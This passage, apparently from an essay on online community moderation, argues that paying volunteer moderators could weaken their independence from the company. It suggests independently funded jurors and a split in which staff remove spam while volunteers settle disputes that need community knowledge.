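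Both views can be true of the same work. The self-government view is convincing to the extent that volunteers' decisions stand even when the company dislikes them. Wages alone wouldn't make moderators more independent and might make them less so, because a company that pays moderators can also instruct and dismiss them. Having an independent organizer pay a forum's jurors, as in Ovadya's platform assemblies, would avoid some of this danger. The company could also use its own staff for work that requires no knowledge of the community, such as removing spam and violent images, and leave volunteers the disputes that only members can settle.
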